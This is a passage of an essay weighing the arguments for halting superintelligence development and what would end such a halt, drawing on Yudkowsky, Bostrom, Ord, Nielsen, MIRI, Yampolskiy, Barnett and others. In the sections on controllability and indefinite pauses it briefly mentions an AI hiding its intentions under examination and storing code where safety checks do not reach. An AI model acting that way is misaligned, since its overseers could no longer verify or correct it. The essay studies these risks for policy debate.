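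A competent society might even halt sooner than an inept one. Under the scope argument, a gamble with everyone's life requires a very low limit on risk, and a careful society is more likely to stick to its limit. A defender of the competence reading can answer that competence includes restraint, as it does on Carlsmith's account, and that advocates are complaining about humanity's failure to show it. That is a good answer, but it changes the reading, because advocates would then be asking for what a competent civilization would do anyway and doubting that ours will do it without being pushed.

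The odds Yudkowsky gives dath ilan are also hard to reconcile with the technical version of the table. Dath ilan's people preserve nearly all their dead at low temperatures, and one character reports a market forecast of 97% that they will eventually come back to life, after allowing for everything that could go wrong first. According to a note in the collection, Yudkowsky confirmed that he thinks dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of worlds. If we replace the technical version's 50% with 97%, the average loss from a hard problem falls from 68.5 points to 45 and the average loss from ineptitude rises from 28.5 to 52, which puts most of the blame on civilization.

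The 97% need not contradict his remark that many better worlds die. Moving half of new string theorists into alignment is a small reform compared with recruiting a fifth of a planet's smart people, so the better worlds of his 2022 list may be much less competent than dath ilan. The division of blame between the problem and civilization therefore depends on which imaginary society he compares with ours. The problem looks hard if he picks a slightly better Earth, and Earth looks inept if he picks dath ilan, but no fact about alignment can settle which comparison is right.

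Dath ilan is evidence of what Yudkowsky believes but not that he is right, since he invented both the society and its odds. Even within the fiction, its competence comes with secrecy. One character has no idea why the Keepers oppose teaching average children more computer science, and admits that corrupt Keepers could be steering civilization this way. In the 2022 list, by contrast, a surviving world's plan is "not secret". Many people would consider a government that hid so much from its citizens a failure, however good its chances of solving alignment.

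### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than by being especially careful or wise.

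Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main example. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Governments might have tried closing physics departments or confiscating glass, but sooner or later the secret would have got out and cities would have been destroyed. Bostrom changes only the physics and leaves the society of the 1930s as it was, and this is enough to ruin a civilization that survived the real bomb.

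Bostrom's definition of a vulnerable world nevertheless depends on how society is organized. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. A technology that is a black ball under these conditions might be a grey one under others. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

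He also distinguishes bad luck from bad coordination in a way that helps with AI. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom would attribute the resulting disaster at least partly to their rivalry. He calls a disaster pure bad luck only if even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

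The same question applies to the people building frontier AI. Some executives fear superintelligence but race because their rivals are racing, and an enforceable agreement could stop them. Others believe it will be safe, so coordinating with each other would not make them stop unless they changed their minds. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected many developers to be in the second group, keen to build AGI because they thought it would be wonderful or profitable.

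He also feared a later stage at which hobbyists and intelligence agencies could run such systems. That would resemble a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, in which an agreement between the most powerful states isn't enough because one reckless group can undo it. The further the technology spreads, the more competence a civilization needs to survive it. A failure to coordinate early can therefore look like a hopeless technical problem a few years later.

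Bostrom considers a general halt to technology hopeless, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports holding back particularly dangerous inventions while speeding up protective ones, and says delay can help if civilization is getting better at handling black balls. He thinks general protection against black balls would require effective global governance and governments able to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction. If constant monitoring cost about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of the world's output. Tracing the weakness to civilization doesn't make this remedy more attractive, because such surveillance has its own dangers. Bostrom says almost nothing about them because he thinks people already appreciate them.

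### Too little wisdom or too much power

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that humanity has grown powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom "lags dangerously behind". He thinks humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. On this account, the problem is a lack of wisdom rather than an excess of technology. His remedy, reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, is to manage today's risks and become a society that never poses such risks to itself again.

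This is close to the competence reading, yet in 2020 it did not lead Ord to call for a halt. A reviewer in the Australian Book Review complained that he seemed to lack the courage of his convictions, since he argued only that people should "proceed with caution" on AI. So a low opinion of humanity's wisdom doesn't settle what to do about AI, which also depends on how soon the danger will come and whether caution would be enough.

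*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's more recent hope for something stronger, that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but Ord thinks that if progress is gradual, they will later only need to look at what existing systems can do. Once leaders believe their own families and countries are in danger, self-preservation may persuade them better than sophisticated arguments about extinction.

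If Ord is right, competence depends partly on the technology. The same governments would act more wisely if AI improved step by step than if it improved suddenly, though their failure to learn from early signs of the COVID-19 pandemic is a reason not to count on this. Still, the tables above treat difficulty and competence as independent, and Ord's argument is a good reason to doubt that they are. An AI that gave clear signs of danger would be an easier technical problem and would also make its overseers more competent.

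Michael Nielsen worries more about power itself. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power to improve it and to damage it. He takes the idea partly from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote of technological power in 1955 that "its danger is intrinsic". Nielsen thinks that scientists, under today's institutions, will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group with typical education and resources do catastrophic damage. He expects superintelligence to make this happen much sooner.

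An obedient AI would not remove this danger. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and it could have done terrible harm with a superintelligence that followed its orders. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligning a powerful AI system to trying to prevent fires by making matches safe. People control fire with safer building materials, alarms and fire codes rather than by redesigning matches, and the United States spends more than $300 billion a year on such measures.

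Nielsen comes closer to technological pessimism than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He writes that science and technology themselves, not only superintelligence, now seem to him the fundamental threat, and he considered giving up his career over it. But he worries because he still expects research to succeed. He also calls himself an optimist, and says that without superintelligence on the horizon he would probably leave the wider problem to future generations.

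Oddly, his view of technology makes good institutions more important and solving alignment less so. If aligned AI can still spread destructive power, an inept society is in danger even when alignment is easy. Suppose that society's chance in the technical version is 60% instead of 90%, and the other numbers stay the same. A hard alignment problem then lowers the chance by an average of 53.5 points, down from 68.5, while ineptitude lowers it by an average of 43.5 points, up from 28.5.

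Nielsen also thinks that whether something is a recipe for ruin usually depends on circumstances. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous to people who have already built a working shield. He allows for "dominant" recipes that would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, such as a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. The only likely protection against a dominant recipe would be to suppress the research leading to it. We could then fairly blame nature for nearly all of the danger, and even the wisest society would need a halt. If dath ilan would solve alignment 97% of the time, as Yudkowsky believes, then superintelligence is not a dominant recipe.

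### When more competence means more danger

Nielsen offers an explanation for why a civilization can be good at some things and bad at others. Markets supply safety well when customers can see the harm and companies pay for it. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because a crash costs an airline and its suppliers so much. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with asbestos and carbon dioxide. Nielsen expects many of the dangers from superintelligence to be like that. The society that made flying safe could therefore handle AI badly without becoming less competent.

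A general improvement in competence could even make things worse. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a 2022 post, discusses what would happen if governments adopted several policies its author considers sensible on other grounds: admitting more skilled immigrants, allowing cheaper and denser housing around San Francisco, and building plenty of nuclear and renewable power. Talented people would gather near the AI companies, experiments would cost less, and growth would bring in more money for research, so AGI would arrive sooner. Alignment research would also speed up, but the author expects the lost time to matter more.

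The "valley" is a stretch in which a civilization becomes less likely to survive as it becomes better run. In an example with invented numbers, a stagnant society that never manages to build superintelligence might have an 80% chance of surviving the century. A society good enough to build it but not to align it might have a 10% chance, and one like dath ilan a 97% chance. As the stagnant society improved, its chance of survival would fall by 70 percentage points before it began to rise. If our civilization is in the valley, its skill at making chips and raising money contributes to the danger as much as its failures do.

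The post concludes that people who think AI risk outweighs everything else should not support the policies and perhaps should oppose them. Its author finds this conclusion "very distasteful" and looks for objections to it. The policies might have too little effect on AI to matter. AGI might come too soon for them to make a difference, or so late that decades of stagnation would do more harm. Stagnation could also bring political collapse. Or there may be no valley, because a civilization sensible enough to pursue growth well would probably handle AI well too. The author finds these objections underwhelming, even taken together.

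The objection about timing has become stronger since 2022. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, which is less time than it usually takes to plan and build a nuclear power station. The hope that good sense in one area brings good sense in others is weaker, since the United States has led the world in AI while keeping housing near its AI companies scarce and expensive.

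A reader of the post replied that every major new technology, including machine guns and nuclear weapons, raises this worry. The reader thought the valley might well exist but that knowing about it could not guide any decision, because the people building the tools are not the people worrying about them and nobody can stop the builders. In the reader's view, all anyone could do was try to make society saner fast enough. This argument depends on a halt being impossible, which advocates of a halt dispute.

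A halt would also spare its advocates from having to choose between cheap energy and slower AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares champion nuclear energy, but they might have to oppose it if cheap electricity brings superintelligence closer. If governments capped the training of new models, cheap power and a growing economy could make people richer without shortening the time left for alignment. Without a cap, anyone who shares their view of the danger has some reason to hope that civilization stays bad at building power stations and houses, even if they also complain that it is incompetent.

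## What would end the halt, according to its different advocates

A halt has no fixed end date, but most of its advocates have said what would persuade them to end it. These conditions help show what each advocate doubts. An advocate who doubts civilization should be willing to restart AI development once people or their institutions have improved enough, but one who thinks nobody could ever control a superintelligence has no reason to restart it, however well people organise themselves. An advocate who mainly fears unemployment or the power of AI companies might still object even after researchers had solved alignment.

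### Better science or smarter people

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wanted a halt to last until humanity's understanding of AI had "drastically changed" and owners could secure their systems. By 2026 MIRI was calling for a moratorium "for as long as necessary", which is vaguer still. Scher and colleagues, on MIRI's governance team, suggest more definite conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, going back years, of solving the problems they take on.
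- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls stop people from misusing AI or spreading it.
- A project that the whole world can monitor develops AI with due caution.

People could meet all of these conditions without AI turning out to be a different kind of technology, so the conditions fit the competence reading well. Scher and colleagues think meeting them could take decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for a long one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also admit that a halt could end for worse reasons, such as leaders dropping the treaty to build superintelligence themselves because they suspect a rival of building it in secret.

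The first condition would be hard to verify because, during a halt, researchers could test their methods only on systems weak enough to be legal. Lessons from those systems may not carry over to a superintelligence, according to premise 2 of the competence reading. If so, even a long record of success would be weak evidence that restarting was safe. Soares's test of predicting odd failures in advance would give better evidence.

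Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (copying a person's brain into a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. MIRI's staff differ in how hopeful they are about alignment without this step. Soares prefers it in large part because regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to resume work on AI, whereas it would be much clearer whether enhancement had worked, and the risks would be far lower. This reason fits the competence reading, though better institutions alone would not satisfy him. He and Yudkowsky are also unlikely to have lost faith in technology, since they propose brain uploading as a way out.

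Appeals to the public tend to be less exact. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asks researchers not to build general superintelligence without "clear evidence" that it is safe. He would keep specialised systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars, and he remains optimistic about what AI can do for people. He writes that a pause would give people time to find out "whether and under what conditions" they can safely go further, which leaves open the possibility that they never can.

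Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he sets no condition for ending the ban. He says there is "no technical solution in sight", and that even if one brilliant scientist found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. By that argument, solving alignment would not be enough to end the ban unless governments could make everyone use the solution.

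### Scientific consensus and public consent

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute released the statement in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and more than 71,000 people have signed it.

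The first condition relies on scientists to recognise a solution, which Yudkowsky doubts they can do. Anyone who thinks this condition is enough has more confidence in science than he does, though perhaps no more in AI companies. The second condition has little to do with competence. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could refuse it, so a very capable civilization would still need the public's consent. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory gives this kind of reason for signing, arguing that unless the world agrees to develop superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

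The signatories' comments collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) show that a signature reveals little about motives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the statement is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry says superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists can never honestly reach the consensus that would end the prohibition, so he and Russell signed the same text with very different expectations.

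Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". A proof of safety would address the danger but not the immorality. Yet Moore also wants people to develop AI tools rapidly to cure diseases, and another evangelical leader, Walter Kim, calls AI an "amazing technology". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to companies that would use AI to groom children and sell advertising. Companies could still make money this way with perfectly aligned systems.

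In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of robust regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized the results by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he got that figure by subtracting 5% from 100%, he counted people without an opinion as opponents.

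Hardin's announcement of the poll gives no sample size and does not compare people's answers with their trust in institutions or their attitude to technology. The figures are therefore evidence that a halt is popular, but we can't use them to test the competence reading or Robin Hanson's suspicion that fear of AI is mostly fear of change. A survey could test both by asking the same people about a halt, their trust in scientists, companies and governments, and their views on other technologies such as nuclear power and vaccines. If the competence reading holds for the public, low trust should predict support for a halt even among people who like the other technologies.

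### Jobs and corporate power

Some politicians who want to stop AI have wider aims than alignment. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) explains a bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. The bill would ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed a law that ensured "the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ended the moratorium. That law would also have to require government approval of AI products before release. People could argue indefinitely about what ensures prosperity, and the moratorium would continue for as long as Congress failed to agree on a law.

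In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Superintelligence would stay illegal after that, with up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tried to build it. Sanders said the future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He evidently distrusts AI companies, but he trusts a new government regulator to oversee advanced AI. The competence reading therefore fits his view of companies better than his view of government.

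"Permanent" may also mean less than it seems to, since Congress can repeal any law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two AI company employees who support the bill but don't rule out building superintelligence one day. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

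The bill's definition of what it bans may matter more than the length of its pause. It would forbid any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower threshold than outperforming humans at nearly all tasks. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI's president said the company's new model might count as AGI. If a court agreed, the permanent ban could begin at about the level of the best existing models, and very little would be allowed after the temporary pause ended.

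### How aligned AI could still disempower people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so companies can profit by making those things. Governments depend on taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to listen to people.

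If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets $60 of every $100 in tax from wages. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If wages supplied only $5, it could ignore the strike. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Owners who kept people in charge of important decisions would lose business to owners who did not.

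People might notice this and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder to organise against them. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to tasks the machines couldn't do, but this may not be possible with an AI that is better at nearly everything. The weakest part of the argument may be its pessimism about the early stages, when people would still have votes, savings and most of the jobs. They could use that power to secure a share of AI's profits if they acted before losing it.

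Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and aligning individual systems is not sufficient. Someone who agreed might refuse to end a halt until institutions could be relied on to serve people they no longer needed. This is doubt about civilization, but it doesn't fit the competence reading, because people lose control even though civilization solves alignment in time. It is closer to the theory of *Inadequate Equilibria*, in which everyone follows their own incentives and the result is one that hardly anyone wants. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want progress on unemployment and concentrated power before they lift restrictions.

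### The argument that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy has challenged advocates of alignment on premise 1 for years. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complained that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence in principle. Computer scientists usually check whether a problem is unsolvable before spending much effort on it. His criticism of people who simply assert that alignment is possible is fair, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

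*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. He thinks this would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he likens to a perpetual motion machine, a physical impossibility. The AI would keep learning and rewriting itself, and malicious people would interfere with it. Controlling it would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that even with simpler software, and a single failure with a superintelligence could be final. Mathematical checks can approach certainty but never reach it, and an AI could store parts of its code in places that the checks don't cover.

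Some of this is a matter of arithmetic. Let *r*₁ be the chance that control fails in the first year, *r*₂ the chance that it fails in the second if it survived the first, and so on. The chance that it lasts *n* years is

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ)

Yampolskiy is right that a steady risk, however small, makes disaster almost certain eventually. If the risk is 1% every year, control has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, the chance that control lasts forever is about 98%. He would have to show that the risk can't fall fast enough for control to last, and the bugs in all complex software don't show this, since most bugs aren't fatal. He could answer that an AI that keeps rewriting itself is more likely to become riskier with age.

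*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a theorem that among all possible policies, meaning complete rules for how a system behaves, the safe ones take up zero volume. Safe policies could still be findable, just as whole numbers are easy to find even though they take up zero length on the number line. The theorem would be alarming if developers picked policies at random, but training does not work that way. Another theorem places checking a system's safety among problems for which no known method solves every case quickly. However, developers don't have to solve every case and could try to build a system that is easy to check. The theorems are good reasons to give up on a general safety test, but they don't rule out all safe systems.

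In *Roman Yampolskiy*, a June 2026 episode of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, Yampolskiy described his demand as a pause that depends on someone solving the problem of controlling AI. He said the pause "becomes a permanent ban" if he is right that nobody can, and that he will be very happy if he is wrong. In *Don’t Build Gods*, an episode of The Great Simplification podcast, he recommends narrow AI tools for specific problems. He has lost faith in one technology but still has a good deal of faith in others, so neither the competence reading nor the charge of general technological pessimism describes him well.

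He also doubts that smarter humans would help much. He told the podcast that people can solve problems for agents less intelligent than themselves, but not for more intelligent ones. His example of a practical limit was a proof a billion pages long, which no human could check. A computer could check it, as Lean does for mathematicians, but someone would still have to make sure the proof established the right thing.

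Not everyone who believes AI can't be controlled calls for a halt. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts that only never building superintelligence would absolutely guarantee safety, and that a freeze would have to be permanent and universal. But it concludes that no one could reliably enforce such a freeze, and recommends a "social contract" between people and AI.

A useful way to separate all these advocates is to imagine that researchers solved alignment tomorrow and everyone could check the solution.

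| What the advocate is waiting for | Would they end the halt? | Does the competence reading fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Better science and secure systems | Yes, if nobody could steal or misuse the systems | Yes |
| Smarter humans | Probably, since their job was to find the solution | Mostly, though better institutions would not be enough |
| Scientific consensus and public consent | Only if the public agreed | For the first condition, not the second |
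| Limits on corporate power and protection for workers | Probably not | Only for their view of companies |
| Institutions that serve people they no longer need | No | No, though this is also doubt about civilization |
| Evidence that control is possible | Yes, but they expect nobody to find it | No |

### Conditions that nobody may ever meet

An exit condition that is never met has the same effect as outright opposition. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that even a halt meant to be temporary could last indefinitely. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

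He pointed out that some moratoriums end quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms, while others become lasting policy. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a plan to close every nuclear power station in the country.

Barnett thought a halt to AI would probably become hard to lift too. The main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, so he doubted that companies could prove a system safe within decades, or perhaps centuries. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance almost overnight once the halt ended, and officials who foresaw this would hesitate to end it. He also expected people with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, to take over the campaign and keep the halt going. The data centre bill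 of March 2026 gives that prediction some support, because it requires prosperity as well as safety.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for his argument. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that it would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Regulators kept adding requirements, each of which a builder could in principle meet, until building became too expensive, though the government never banned new nuclear plants. Yudkowsky and Soares advocate nuclear energy, so in this case safety rules stopped something they want.

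Barnett's argument concerns the effects of a halt, so it could be correct even if every advocate sincerely hoped to restart. Advocates could make their sincerity easier to judge by saying in advance what evidence would satisfy them and who would assess it. The Future of Life Institute's statement, for example, gives no numerical threshold for "broad scientific consensus." The institute could define it as fewer than 5% of AI researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, down from 38% in 2023. A halt could also end in stages. One reader replied to Barnett that research could continue during a pause, and that governments could allow particular uses of AI as experts found them safe.

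Barnett worried more about what would happen if AI development never restarted. He thought it would eventually take only about 10^24 operations to train an AI of human ability, which would have cost about $1 million in 2023 and is also the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Governments would have to keep lowering such a limit, and he expected that a halt lasting more than a few decades would require something like a global police state. He accepted that this might be worth it if catastrophe was clearly imminent, but he thought GPT-4 understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he found the arguments for catastrophe abstract, a criticism that is harder to make after the Hugging Face break-in.

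A reply from the same year cited nuclear power as evidence for the other side. Someone told in 1978 that the United States would start building almost no new reactors over the next 35 years might have predicted a war or a dictatorship. Neither happened, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The writer found that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. There is far less evidence about a thousand-year pause, which would require each generation to persuade the next to keep it.

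The reply also disputed Scott Alexander's 2023 estimate that without AI there was a more than 50% chance that within a century humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. His fears included engineered diseases, falling birth rates and worsening governments. The writer thought none of these dangers came close to 50%, and that people could work on them without AI. But if Alexander is right, a halt that never ends is more dangerous than the AI it prevents, and the conditions for ending a halt are at least as important as the halt itself.

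### Whether human enhancement could come in time

Yudkowsky and Soares's condition for ending the halt depends on technology that does not yet exist. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years, or about 2032. An embryo whose genes doctors edited today would turn 25 in about 2052. Without a halt, enhanced researchers would therefore arrive two decades too late, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt first.

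Readers of MIRI's strategy update disagreed about how quickly enhancement could raise human intelligence. One noted that thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence slightly, and expected progress to take decades or generations of embryo selection. Another replied that editing the known variants could raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though editing adults would achieve much less. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has tested this on people.

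Suppose it takes ten years to make gene editing safe and legal, 25 for the children to grow up, and ten more for them to solve alignment. A treaty with a 95% chance of surviving each year has about a 10% chance of lasting those 45 years. With a 99% chance each year, it has about a 64% chance. If today's researchers could solve alignment in 15 years instead, the treaty's chances of lasting long enough would be about 46% and 86%. Waiting for smarter people makes the science easier, but governments would have to keep the treaty three times as long, and the same advocates rate governments poorly.

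Uploading would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but scientists can't scan a brain in anywhere near enough detail. One reader observed that whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person inside it. Another thought that an upload with faster thinking and other improvements would amount to a superintelligence, and might change in ways nobody intended. Some people would still trust an upload more than other AI because it started out as a human.

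When a reader asked whether MIRI would help to explore ways of enhancing human intelligence, its staff answered that encouraging others to do so would probably make more sense. That is reasonable for a small institute, but it makes ending the halt depend on people who may never take up the work. Another reader suggested trying something easier first, an alignment programme lasting the five or six years that students commonly spend on a bachelor's and a master's degree. Nobody had set one up. If its graduates made good progress, the obstacle would turn out to have been education rather than human intelligence, which would fit the competence reading better.

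The law is another obstacle to gene editing. Katja Grace lists the genetic modification of babies among the technologies that people have held back, and Alexander called genetic enhancement "even more bannable" than AI. A world cautious enough to halt AI for 45 years might well keep forbidding the gene editing that was supposed to end the halt. People of ordinary intelligence would then have to work on alignment themselves, though with more time than they have now.
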